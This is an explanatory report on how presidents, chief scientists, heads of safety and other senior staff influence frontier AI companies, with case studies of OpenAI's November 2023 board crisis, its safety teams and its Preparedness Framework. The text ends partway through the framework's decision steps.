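# How executives and senior staff below the chief executive influence frontier AI companies

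## Senior roles at AI companies and how influence can be judged

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, train some of the most capable AI models in existence. The public knows each company mainly through its chief executive, but other senior staff help run it. A president may handle daily operations, a chief scientist may choose which research gets done, and a head of safety may advise on whether a new model is ready for release. The researchers and safety report writers below them manage few people but know things that the executives need to know. Company law determines some of what these people can do. Much of the rest depends on each company's own documents and on whom the chief executive trusts.

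### Who appoints, overrules and dismisses whom

Many large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages a company's business or directs the people who do. Directors, the members of the board, act by majority vote, so a single director, even the chair, can ordinarily decide little alone. Officers, such as a president or chief scientist, manage the company under the board's authority. Senior staff here means influential employees who are not officers, such as research leads.

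Shareholders elect the directors and can usually remove them by majority vote, with or without a reason. The board chooses the officers, unless the bylaws (the company's internal rules) set another method, and the officers hire and dismiss the staff. A majority shareholder normally cannot appoint a new president directly, but can replace directors who refuse to appoint one.

Directors often delegate the running of the firm to officers, and the other officers then report to the chief executive, as a business-law textbook from Lumen Learning explains. A reporting line shows whom a person answers to, and so who can overrule or dismiss that person. It can run through someone other than the chief executive. In August 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the chief revenue officer to tell her that her time at the company was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI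 Toward Cybersecurity*. The call establishes that Brockman delivered the news, but not that he made the decision.

One person can be both an officer and a director. A board can vote to dismiss a president, but shareholders generally decide whether to remove her from the board. Daniela Amodei holds both positions at Anthropic. As president, she ranks below the chief executive, her brother Dario Amodei, but she also chairs the board that can dismiss him.

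A company's charter, its founding legal document, can change nearly all of this. The most common way is to create a special class of shares whose holders elect particular directors, and only those holders can then remove those directors without cause. Formal authority is power written into a charter, policy, contract or share class. Informal influence is the ability to affect decisions through expertise, information, trust or the threat to leave, and employees can have it over their superiors. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to trace one such reversal.

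### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of such companies to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public purpose. In Anthropic's case, that purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run.

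Few people can enforce the duty. Directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue over the balance. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. A director satisfies the duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of the result.

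A Delaware court first applied these rules in July 2026. The company in the case needed money and raised it from two existing investors, on terms that would increase their holding from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available. The judge held in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026) that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to pursue price alone, and he dismissed the claims. He left open whether courts should still examine such sales more closely than everyday decisions. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) interprets the ruling as giving careful boards "significant protection and flexibility".

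That flexibility lets a board delay a profitable model for the sake of safety or release one over safety objections, with little risk that a court will reverse either choice. The people who can persuade the directors therefore have more influence than the legal form might suggest.

### What the titles usually mean

Delaware law does not define the familiar officer titles. A company's bylaws or board set its officers' titles and duties, and the only duty the statute assigns to an officer is keeping the minutes.

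The title "president" varies the most in meaning. In the standard American usage that Lumen Learning describes, the president is the chief executive, but at OpenAI and Anthropic they are different people. Brockman's responsibilities at OpenAI changed greatly while he remained president. He lost his board seat in 2023 and later took leave, yet Goldman's *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (2025) reported that he was leading the company's vast data-centre programme. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) reported that he took over the ChatGPT product business in July 2026. By late August he was running daily operations, according to reporting by The Verge summarised in Parekh's *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman* (2026).

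A chief scientist usually sets the direction of research and vouches for its quality. This authority tends to rest on past results. When OpenAI named Jakub Pachocki chief scientist, it cited his leadership of the work on GPT-4, an earlier flagship model. A chief scientist may or may not manage the researchers. OpenAI also has a chief research officer, Mark Chen, whom it charged in *Leadership updates* (2025) with pushing the frontier "in capability and safety" and with tying research to products. An outsider cannot tell from the two titles which man would prevail in a disagreement.

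A chief technology officer is typically responsible for engineering, which includes the software and computing systems a company uses to train its models and serve them to customers. At an AI company, that work is hard to separate from research, so the chief technology officer can have a large say over both.

Chief operating officers manage the business side, such as sales, partnerships and internal administration. Nate Bennett and Stephen Miles interviewed holders of the job across many industries for a 2006 book and concluded that there was "no agreed-upon description" of it, according to Georgia Tech's *Researchers Demystify Role of COO in New Book*. They sorted the people they studied into seven types: the executor of the chief executive's strategy, the agent of a reorganisation, the mentor to an inexperienced chief executive, the "other half" who supplies missing skills, the partner,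 the heir apparent, and the valued manager whom the company promotes to keep a competitor from hiring them. A mentor can probably say no to a chief executive, which an executor mostly cannot do. Bennett and Miles concluded that the job varies because companies shape it around the chief executive's needs.

The head of safety oversees tests for dangerous capabilities, the design of safeguards and advice on release. Many companies set out the procedure in a published safety framework, which states which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. The reporting line is particularly important because a head of safety who answers directly to the chief executive can take an objection to the person who makes the final decision, whereas one who answers to the head of research must first persuade someone whose projects the objection would slow. According to Jackson Chen's Engadget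 article *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026), OpenAI was reportedly replacing its head of safety in July 2026 with an executive in charge of both research and safety. Combining the two jobs may give safety more weight in research planning, but it also means that one person settles conflicts that two people would otherwise have argued out in front of the chief executive.

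Titles are also a poor guide to how many people have influence. The Information's organisation chart of Anthropic (2026) listed 64 people with power, including directors and members of an outside oversight body, at a company of about 3,000. The management scholar Sydney Finkelstein observed in *Power in Top Management Teams* (1991) that most large firms have many officers but an inner circle is mostly responsible for setting policy, which suggests that fewer than 64 people have real influence at Anthropic.

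### Six means of influence

Written decision rights are the easiest form of influence to identify. If a safety framework requires a named officer's approval before a model is released, that officer can block the release by withholding approval. The strength of this right depends on who can amend the framework, since an executive with that power could remove the approval requirement.

Senior staff can also exert influence less visibly, by controlling what the board learns. Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees, so a board has limited legal reason to check those reports itself. An officer who describes a safety test as complete but leaves out the part that failed may determine how the board votes. A critic can also influence the board by telling directors what the officer left out.

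Executives and senior staff can also exert influence through the allocation of computing power and staff. Training and testing a large model takes many specialised chips, which AI companies ration among their teams. Executives can therefore nearly halt a research project by denying it chips, without openly opposing the work. People familiar with an OpenAI safety team told Fortune (2024) that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra computing capacity.

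Shareholder votes matter because they decide who sits on the board, and they need not be proportional to ownership. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, describes an unusual division of votes. A company belonging to the seven co-founders would hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. A trust would elect most of the directors, and employees other than the founders would vote on a few limited questions. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of the five classes of stock is for sale to the public.

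Senior staff can influence a company by leaving or threatening to leave, because a few researchers are very hard to replace. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI, and they created a competitor to it when they left. A threat to leave is useful only while others at the company believe it, and someone who has left can no longer vote, sign documents or attend meetings there.

The last way senior staff can exert influence is by speaking or spending money outside the company. A researcher who publishes a warning can draw in legislators and journalists whom the chief executive does not control, and an officer who funds political campaigns can affect the laws that apply to every AI company.

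People often use several sources of influence at once, and one can make up for the lack of another. A scientist with no decision rights may still get her way if the board trusts her account and the company fears losing her.

### What would have happened otherwise

A person influenced a decision if it would have gone differently without them, but nobody can directly observe what would have happened without them. Suppose a head of safety asks for two more weeks of testing and the company releases its model two weeks late. The request may have caused the delay, but the engineers may have been behind schedule anyway, or the chief executive may have already decided to wait and welcomed advice that justified it.

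Real influence can also be overlooked. If a chief executive never proposes a release because he knows the head of safety would fight it, no record will show that influence. Agreement is also hard to interpret, because chief executives promote people who share their views. A subordinate who always seems to get his way may simply want what the chief executive wants.

The most informative cases for judging influence are open disagreements in which the officer and the chief executive wanted different things and one of them gave way. Dated records help if they show the plan before and after the person stepped in. Any judgment should also account for others pushing in the same direction, since a president who joins a campaign that investors and customers have nearly won has added little. A departure allows a comparison of the same company with and without the person, but people tend to leave when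 policy has already turned against them, so a policy change that seems to result from a resignation may have prompted it.

Statistics help only partly. Finkelstein (1992), in the journal version of his paper, noted that very few scholars had tried to measure top managers' power. Finkelstein, Hambrick and Cannella (2009), in *Strategic Leadership*, still discussed a "doubtful view" of whether managers matter.

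### Ranking the evidence

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without a particular executive or staff member, so most judgements of influence rely on someone's account of what happened. Accounts tend to be more reliable when the source risks more by saying something false, so a rough ranking puts sworn testimony and official filings first, company policies second, interviews with named people third and anonymous reports last.

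A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and a company that misleads investors in a filing risks lawsuits, but both kinds of evidence have gaps. Witnesses answer the questions lawyers ask, often years later and often with a stake in the case. Filings describe formal authority precisely but usually contain little about how people use it. For example, a reader can learn exactly how many votes the founders hold without learning how they settle disagreements. Regulators also don't vouch for the contents. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 carries the standard warning that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged the document's accuracy or adequacy, and adds that the information is incomplete and may change.

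Company policies and announcements are good evidence of who was supposed to decide, but they go out of date quickly, and a company can ignore them without saying so. In March 2025 OpenAI put its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, in charge of business and day-to-day operations. By August 2026 Parekh listed him among the executives who were leaving, with Brockman running operations.

People who give interviews under their own names stake their reputations on what they say. *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026) draws on long conversations with the company's leaders, and in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (Pachocki, Chen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's two research heads explain how they set priorities for computing power. Such interviews are useful for learning how executives understand their own jobs. They are less informative about conflict, because serving executives have to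 promote the company and keep working with their colleagues. People who have left speak more freely, but they have reasons to slant their accounts. Someone who resigned may want the resignation to look principled, someone who was pushed out may want revenge, and the founder of a rival firm gains if the old employer looks reckless. Some still own shares in the company they are criticising.

Readers cannot weigh the motives of anonymous sources, and several sources may be repeating what one colleague told them. Fortune relied on unnamed people for its account of the refused computing requests, and the two executives those people named did not respond to the magazine. Documents from the time, such as the internal messages Lovely obtained, strengthen such reports a good deal, although whoever leaks messages chooses which ones to leak.

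The ranking measures only reliability, and reliable evidence can reveal little about influence. An anonymous account of a meeting at which someone lost an argument is better evidence of their influence than a sworn statement of their job title. At any level of the ranking, the most persuasive evidence comes from a person whom it embarrasses, such as a chief executive who admits to having backed down or a departed critic who concedes that the company had already planned to do what he demanded.

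## OpenAI, November 2023: the chief scientist and the technology chief go to the board

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had given the directors much of their evidence against Altman, but after the dismissal both signed a letter demanding his return.

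Unusually for a boardroom dispute, most of the people involved have described it under oath. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who left its board in 2018, sued the company and its leaders in 2024, arguing that they had abandoned the charitable mission he had funded. Lawyers deposed the main participants in 2025, and the court unsealed parts of the depositions in January 2026. A jury in Oakland, California, heard three weeks of testimony that spring. Musk's lawyers wanted to make Altman look untrustworthy, so they asked mostly about his alleged lies, while OpenAI's lawyers asked how much his accusers had done to check their claims.

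In May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The trial therefore did not settle whether Altman had misled anyone or whether the directors had good reason to fire him.

### Six directors, four votes

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in autumn 2023 a nonprofit board of six directors still controlled its business. Three were executives: Altman, Sutskever and the president, Greg Brockman, who also chaired the board. The other three, usually called the independent directors, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. Under the usual majority rule, removing Altman took four votes. Sutskever had one vote, but Murati,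 who reported to Altman, was not on the board.

*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces the pages the court released from Sutskever's deposition of 1 October 2025. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the vote. He rejected the word "planning", because for most of that time removal was not feasible. He was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession, for reasons he no longer remembered, which changed the balance of the board. Reuters reported from the trial that he spent about a year gathering evidence, which sounds more like a campaign, but in the deposition he said he collected the documents when the directors asked for them.

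Meanwhile, the independent directors had been losing confidence in Altman for their own reasons. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release in 2022 from screenshots on Twitter, and that she was not surprised because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, said the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of warning (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). Zilis is the mother of four of Musk's children and so was not a neutral witness, but her account matches Toner's on this point.

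*'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) collects deposition passages that describe several more disputes. At a dinner, other founders and investors asked D'Angelo about OpenAI's startup fund. He put their questions to the board, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned the fund. Altman had not told them, although he was supposed to have no financial interest in OpenAI. In April 2023 Altman proposed that D'Angelo leave the board over a conflict of interest, because a Quora product used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had already agreed that the disqualifying conflict was close involvement with a company that trained competing models, and Quora trained none. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had begun to supervise the company more actively. The board also deadlocked over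 adding an AI safety specialist. Toner said that Altman contributed to the deadlock and generally proposed people with commercial backgrounds.

Sutskever was not an obvious ally of these directors. In 2023 he rarely spoke to Toner or McCauley. That October, Toner published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic, and he thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed her departure with Altman and at one point supported it. According to Field and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Altman then told him that another director had suggested Toner resign, and that director denied saying so. The director was McCauley, who could judge the claim from her own memory once someone repeated it to her.

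### The memo and its sources

Sutskever took his concerns to the three independent directors, and after some discussion they asked for evidence. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He testified that he believed dismissing Altman was the appropriate response.

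Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The secrecy made it hard to test the accusations, since the people who could confirm or deny them worked for Altman and might have told him. It also prevented the directors from finding out how the staff would react.

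Sutskever also sent the board a second memo, which criticised Brockman. At the time of the deposition, Sutskever's lawyers had a copy but had not given it to Musk's side, and Sutskever said little about its contents. At the trial, Musk's lawyer told Brockman that a Sutskever memo had criticised him as a manager, and Lopatto (2026) noted that the board removed Brockman shortly after Sutskever prepared it. The memo may have led to Brockman losing his board seat, but the timing does not prove that.

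Most or all of the screenshots in the memo about Altman came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever where he had learned each claim in the memo and whether he had spoken to the people concerned. His answers showed that he had never verified several serious allegations about named people.

| Allegation in the memo | Sutskever's source | Whom he did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| The start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, relaying a conversation with the executive Brad Lightcap | Lightcap |
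| The payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman | Murati | Brockman |
| Altman had misreported a colleague's opinion about a safety review | Murati's screenshots | The colleague, Jason Kwon |
| Altman had subtly retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Material from Murati, including her review of Altman | Diane Yoon, who attended meetings between the two |
| Altman had told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | Sutskever's own dealings with Altman | Eddy did not put this question |

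When Eddy asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him. He had "fully believed" what Murati told him. In the memo he suggested that the directors talk to certain colleagues, including the research executive Bob McGrew, but he did not know whether any of them did. He told Eddy that he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge, and that secondhand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation".

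These admissions, which embarrass Sutskever, show that he was often repeating Murati, so the two were not independent witnesses on most points. Still, the directors had more than hearsay, because they could read the screenshots, which dated from the time of the events, and they spoke to Murati directly.

### What Murati and Toner said under oath

Murati raised her complaints with Altman before the directors became involved, more than a year before the firing. In a document dated 30 September 2022, she wrote that constant panic over projects and people "generates chaos and churn". She asked him to bring concerns to her directly, so that she did not hear them from others, and to use official channels when he wanted changes. Altman had apparently seen the document, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026).

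The jury watched Murati's recorded deposition on 6 May 2026. Khaleej Times reported that she said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Her most specific example involved the deployment safety board, which reviewed new OpenAI models before release. She testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that one new model did not need the safety board's review, and that this was false, according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026). *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that the model was GPT-4 Turbo and that Murati had checked the claim with Kwon, who headed the legal department.

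Murati is a much better witness on this allegation than Sutskever, because Altman made the statement to her. Sutskever did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He told Eddy that at the time he had thought he knew. Murati described her concerns about Altman as "completely management related" and did not present the matter mainly as a safety issue.

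Murati also said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, but Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters. Both statements could be true if she supplied the evidence and joined the conversations hoping the board would restrain Altman rather than remove him. By May 2026 both also had reasons to be careful, because each had founded an AI company and Sutskever still held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion.

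Toner's testimony bears most directly on whether the two executives changed the board's decision. She said that the process began when Sutskever approached her and confided serious concerns about Altman. Fortune (2026) quoted her as saying that a "pattern of behavior" led to the firing, rather than any single act, and that it involved both Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She said that the concerns Sutskever and Murati raised had materially advanced the board's own, and that the directors' conversations with Murati were "a significant factor in our decision to fire Sam". Toner had a motive to share the responsibility, since she lost her seat over the decision, but it would have been more flattering to claim that the directors had uncovered the problem themselves.

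In her deposition, McCauley agreed with a lawyer that six matters had contributed:

- Altman's delays over adding an AI safety expert to the board
- his statement that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4
- his failure to tell the directors about a test of GPT-4 in India that had skipped the joint safety review
- his failure to tell them about ChatGPT before its release
- his claim that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board
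- his statement about the legal department and GPT-4 Turbo, for which the directors had seen screenshots

The lawyer supplied the wording and McCauley mostly answered yes, so the list is better evidence of what the directors discussed than of how much each item mattered to them.

### The firing and the return

On 16 November D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. They had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, looked at either man's personnel file, or consulted Microsoft or any other investor. Altman testified that the directors would tell him only that he had not been consistently candid. He warned them that announcing his firing in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s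 battle*.

The board removed Brockman as a director and chairman but kept him as president. He resigned in response, as the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) reported. The company had now lost two of its leaders, and the directors depended on Murati to explain the decision to the staff.

Murati did not do so. Toner described her as "strikingly unsupportive" and uninterested in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had helped bring about the firing. Murati, Toner said, was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati's explanation was that the board had not followed a process anyone could trust. She said she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared that the company would fall apart. Toner and Murati were each defending their own conduct,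 but messages from the time confirm that Murati was soon working to bring Altman back.

Over the weekend the executive team told the board in a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but that he did not think these were extreme enough.

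The directors also considered a merger with Anthropic, a competitor, in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. They discussed it on a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, on 18 or 19 November. Sutskever did not know which side had first proposed the merger. He was "very unhappy" about the idea. The other directors were much more supportive, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. Toner testified that the merger was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", and that the directors also discussed making Dario Amodei OpenAI's chief executive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

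Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages. She told him that the directors were convinced he had to go and that they wanted someone other than her in charge that night. The directors chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. The messages also indicate that Murati had rehired Altman while she was interim chief executive, and that D'Angelo knew. She wrote that she hoped Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could "help undo this".

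Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI unit, and Nadella offered to take every OpenAI employee. Field and Lopatto reported that he testified he had feared the two men would start a competing company, and had wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology". Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated in a text message that the move would cost $25 billion in payments for employees' OpenAI shares, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included.

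More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft. Murati's name came first. The signatories complained about the way the board had removed the two men and about its decision to replace Murati. According to Toner, though, Murati had told the board that she did not want the interim post unless it could "legitimize" the firing.

Sutskever signed as well. He had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. When a lawyer asked why he withdrew his support for the firing, he answered, "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." The difference between Lightcap's two figures implies that Sutskever's vested shares were then worth about $4 billion. Sutskever denied that he had worried about losing them. Nobody can check that denial, but his explanation fits his resistance to the Anthropic merger and his statement to the jury in 2026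 that he had put his life into the company and "didn't want it to be destroyed".

Early on Monday Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they were close to getting the board to resign, and that Sutskever had signed "our petition". On 21 November OpenAI agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor joined as chairman, along with the economist Larry Summers. Brockman returned as president without a board seat. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 to found a research company, and OpenAI soon disbanded the long-term safety team he had helped lead. Murati also left later. She testified that, after returning, Altman still put off controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear.

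### Altman's answers and the 2024 review

Altman told the jury he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with the old board. Musk's lawyer read him a list of people who had called him dishonest, including Sutskever, Murati and both Amodeis, and asked whether he always told the truth. Altman replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He said he had held his position in the startup fund temporarily and had never received money from it. He was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI shares, and having anyone else hold the fund position would have had tax consequences. That explains why he owned the fund, but it does not answer Toner's complaint that he had not told the board.

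OpenAI gave its main response in March 2024, when it published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. A committee of the new board had hired the firm, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, and found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman regained his board seat. OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which gave later employees a route to the board that Murati had lacked.

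WilmerHale's finding that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" seems to conflict with the later testimony, since three of McCauley's six matters involved safety reviews. Both accounts can be accurate if the directors objected to what Altman had told them about the reviews but did not think the models were dangerous. Toner and McCauley said in a joint statement that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). WilmerHale also found that the old board's public statement, which accused Altman of a lack of candour, accurately recounted its reasons. This supports the view that the directors were honest about their motives, but it does not establish that Altman had deceived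 them.

The review's independence is open to some doubt. Taylor and Summers sat on the committee that commissioned it. McCauley testified that Altman had earlier proposed Taylor as a director and that, as she recalled, Taylor himself had mentioned his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict of interest. Sutskever knew of no reason to question either man's independence, although he had more reason than most to complain. Taylor defended Altman again at the trial, telling the jury that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members".

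The critics largely agree that the board handled the firing badly. Nadella called it "amateur city" and said that nobody ever explained to him what the lack of candour had been. Sutskever stood by his reasons for wanting Altman out, because he thought a company could not reach a grand goal if its executives lacked correct information. But Sutskever, one of the four directors who had signed Altman's removal, told the court that his fellow directors had rushed, lacked experience and accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", as WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reported.

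### Who held the deciding power

Without Sutskever, the board almost certainly could not have dismissed Altman that November. The independent directors had three of the six votes, and neither Altman nor Brockman was likely to supply a fourth. They could not easily have gained one by adding a director, because the board had deadlocked over new members. According to Toner, Sutskever also started the process. He had influence because, unlike most people at the company, he both worked closely enough with Altman to know what executives said about him and had a vote on the board.

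Murati's contribution is harder to estimate. Without her screenshots, the memo would have lacked most of its documents and the best evidence about the safety review. The directors might still have trusted the word of a respected scientist, but they had asked him for documents, which suggests that his word alone was not enough.

McCauley's list gives some support to the view that the board would have acted anyway. The directors knew about ChatGPT and the fight over new members from their own experience, and Toner's distrust began months before Sutskever spoke to her. But at least one of the six matters, the statement about GPT-4 Turbo, rested on Murati's screenshots, and Altman's alleged remark about McCauley reached the directors from a conversation with Sutskever. The strongest objection is again that the independent directors had no majority without Sutskever. They might have moved against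 Altman later if a vacancy or a new member had given them one, but that would have been a separate decision by a board whose membership had changed.

The directors fired Altman without consulting staff or investors, but both groups mattered far more to the reversal. Once Altman and Brockman were off the board, four directors remained, so the other three still had a majority after Sutskever changed sides. They could have outvoted him and kept Shear, but they could not make 750 employees stay, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. The threat of those employees leaving is the best explanation for why the three directors gave way, although the released pages of Sutskever's deposition end just after a lawyer asks him about their reasons.

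However, not everyone signed the letter out of confidence in Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Murati helped lead the staff. She signed first, kept Altman informed during the negotiations and asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to competitors.

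Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it influenced the choice of new directors. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 candidates for the board if Altman returned. They vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined. Nadella described Microsoft's role as making suggestions.

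## OpenAI's heads of safety, 2023 to 2026

Several teams have worked on safety at OpenAI since 2023. Superalignment, which Sutskever helped lead, studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Safety Systems builds protections for the models that customers use, and Preparedness tests whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. AGI Readiness advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can. Mission Alignment promoted OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone.

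The head of Safety Systems was the closest OpenAI had to a head of safety. Three people held that post between 2023 and the summer of 2026, one as interim head. OpenAI's published rules gave none of them the power to block a release, so their influence depended on persuading other executives.

### Superalignment and the promise of computing power

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that date, for use over four years.

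The promise covered a fixed amount of computing power, so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more chips, and the company had until 2027 to deliver. OpenAI could therefore have given the team much less than a fifth of its computing power in the first year without breaking the promise. Leike also could not enforce it, because the executives who had made it decided how to allocate the chips.

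Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI had refused the Superalignment team's requests for computing power. Its anonymous sources said that the team never received anything close to 20%. Leike supported part of their account under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever left. He wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he added, in a post quoted in The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. He did not say how much computing power the team had received.

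OpenAI disbanded the team that same month. Sutskever, the only one of the team's leaders to have held a board seat, had already lost it over the failed attempt to remove Altman. His absence from the board may have made the team's requests easier to refuse, but nobody has published a dated record of refusals that would show whether they became more frequent after November 2023.

Other safety staff were leaving too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, told Fortune that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He said that those who left had not coordinated and described them as "individually giving up". His count depends on whose work he regarded as AGI safety.

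Rosie Campbell, the safety researcher who had signed the 2023 letter calling for Altman's return, testified about the same period at the Musk trial in May 2026. She worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, and said that it had two long-term safety teams when she arrived. One worked on aligning AI with human values, and hers worked on preparing the world for superhuman AI. OpenAI eliminated both as it focused more on products, and about half of her colleagues left rather than take other jobs there, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*.

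Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, but she told the jury that Musk's AI company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. Because that concession hurt the side that had called her, it makes the rest of her testimony more credible. She was well placed to describe what happened to her team. She inferred from those events that OpenAI was abandoning its commitment to safety, but that inference does not establish that any particular model was less safe.

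### Who decides whether OpenAI releases a model

OpenAI adopted its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The first version set up the Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews dangerous capabilities, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

The rules below come from the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches the "Critical" level if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. High models need adequate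 safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

The decision procedure has six steps:

1. OpenAI's staff run automated tests on the model and send a report of its capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group.
2. The group judges whether the model has reached the High or Critical level. If the evidence is unclear, it can ask for a deeper study, which may include tests by outside experts.
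3. For a model that has reached either level, staff write another report on how it could cause severe harm, how well the planned safeguards work and how much risk would remain.
4. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.
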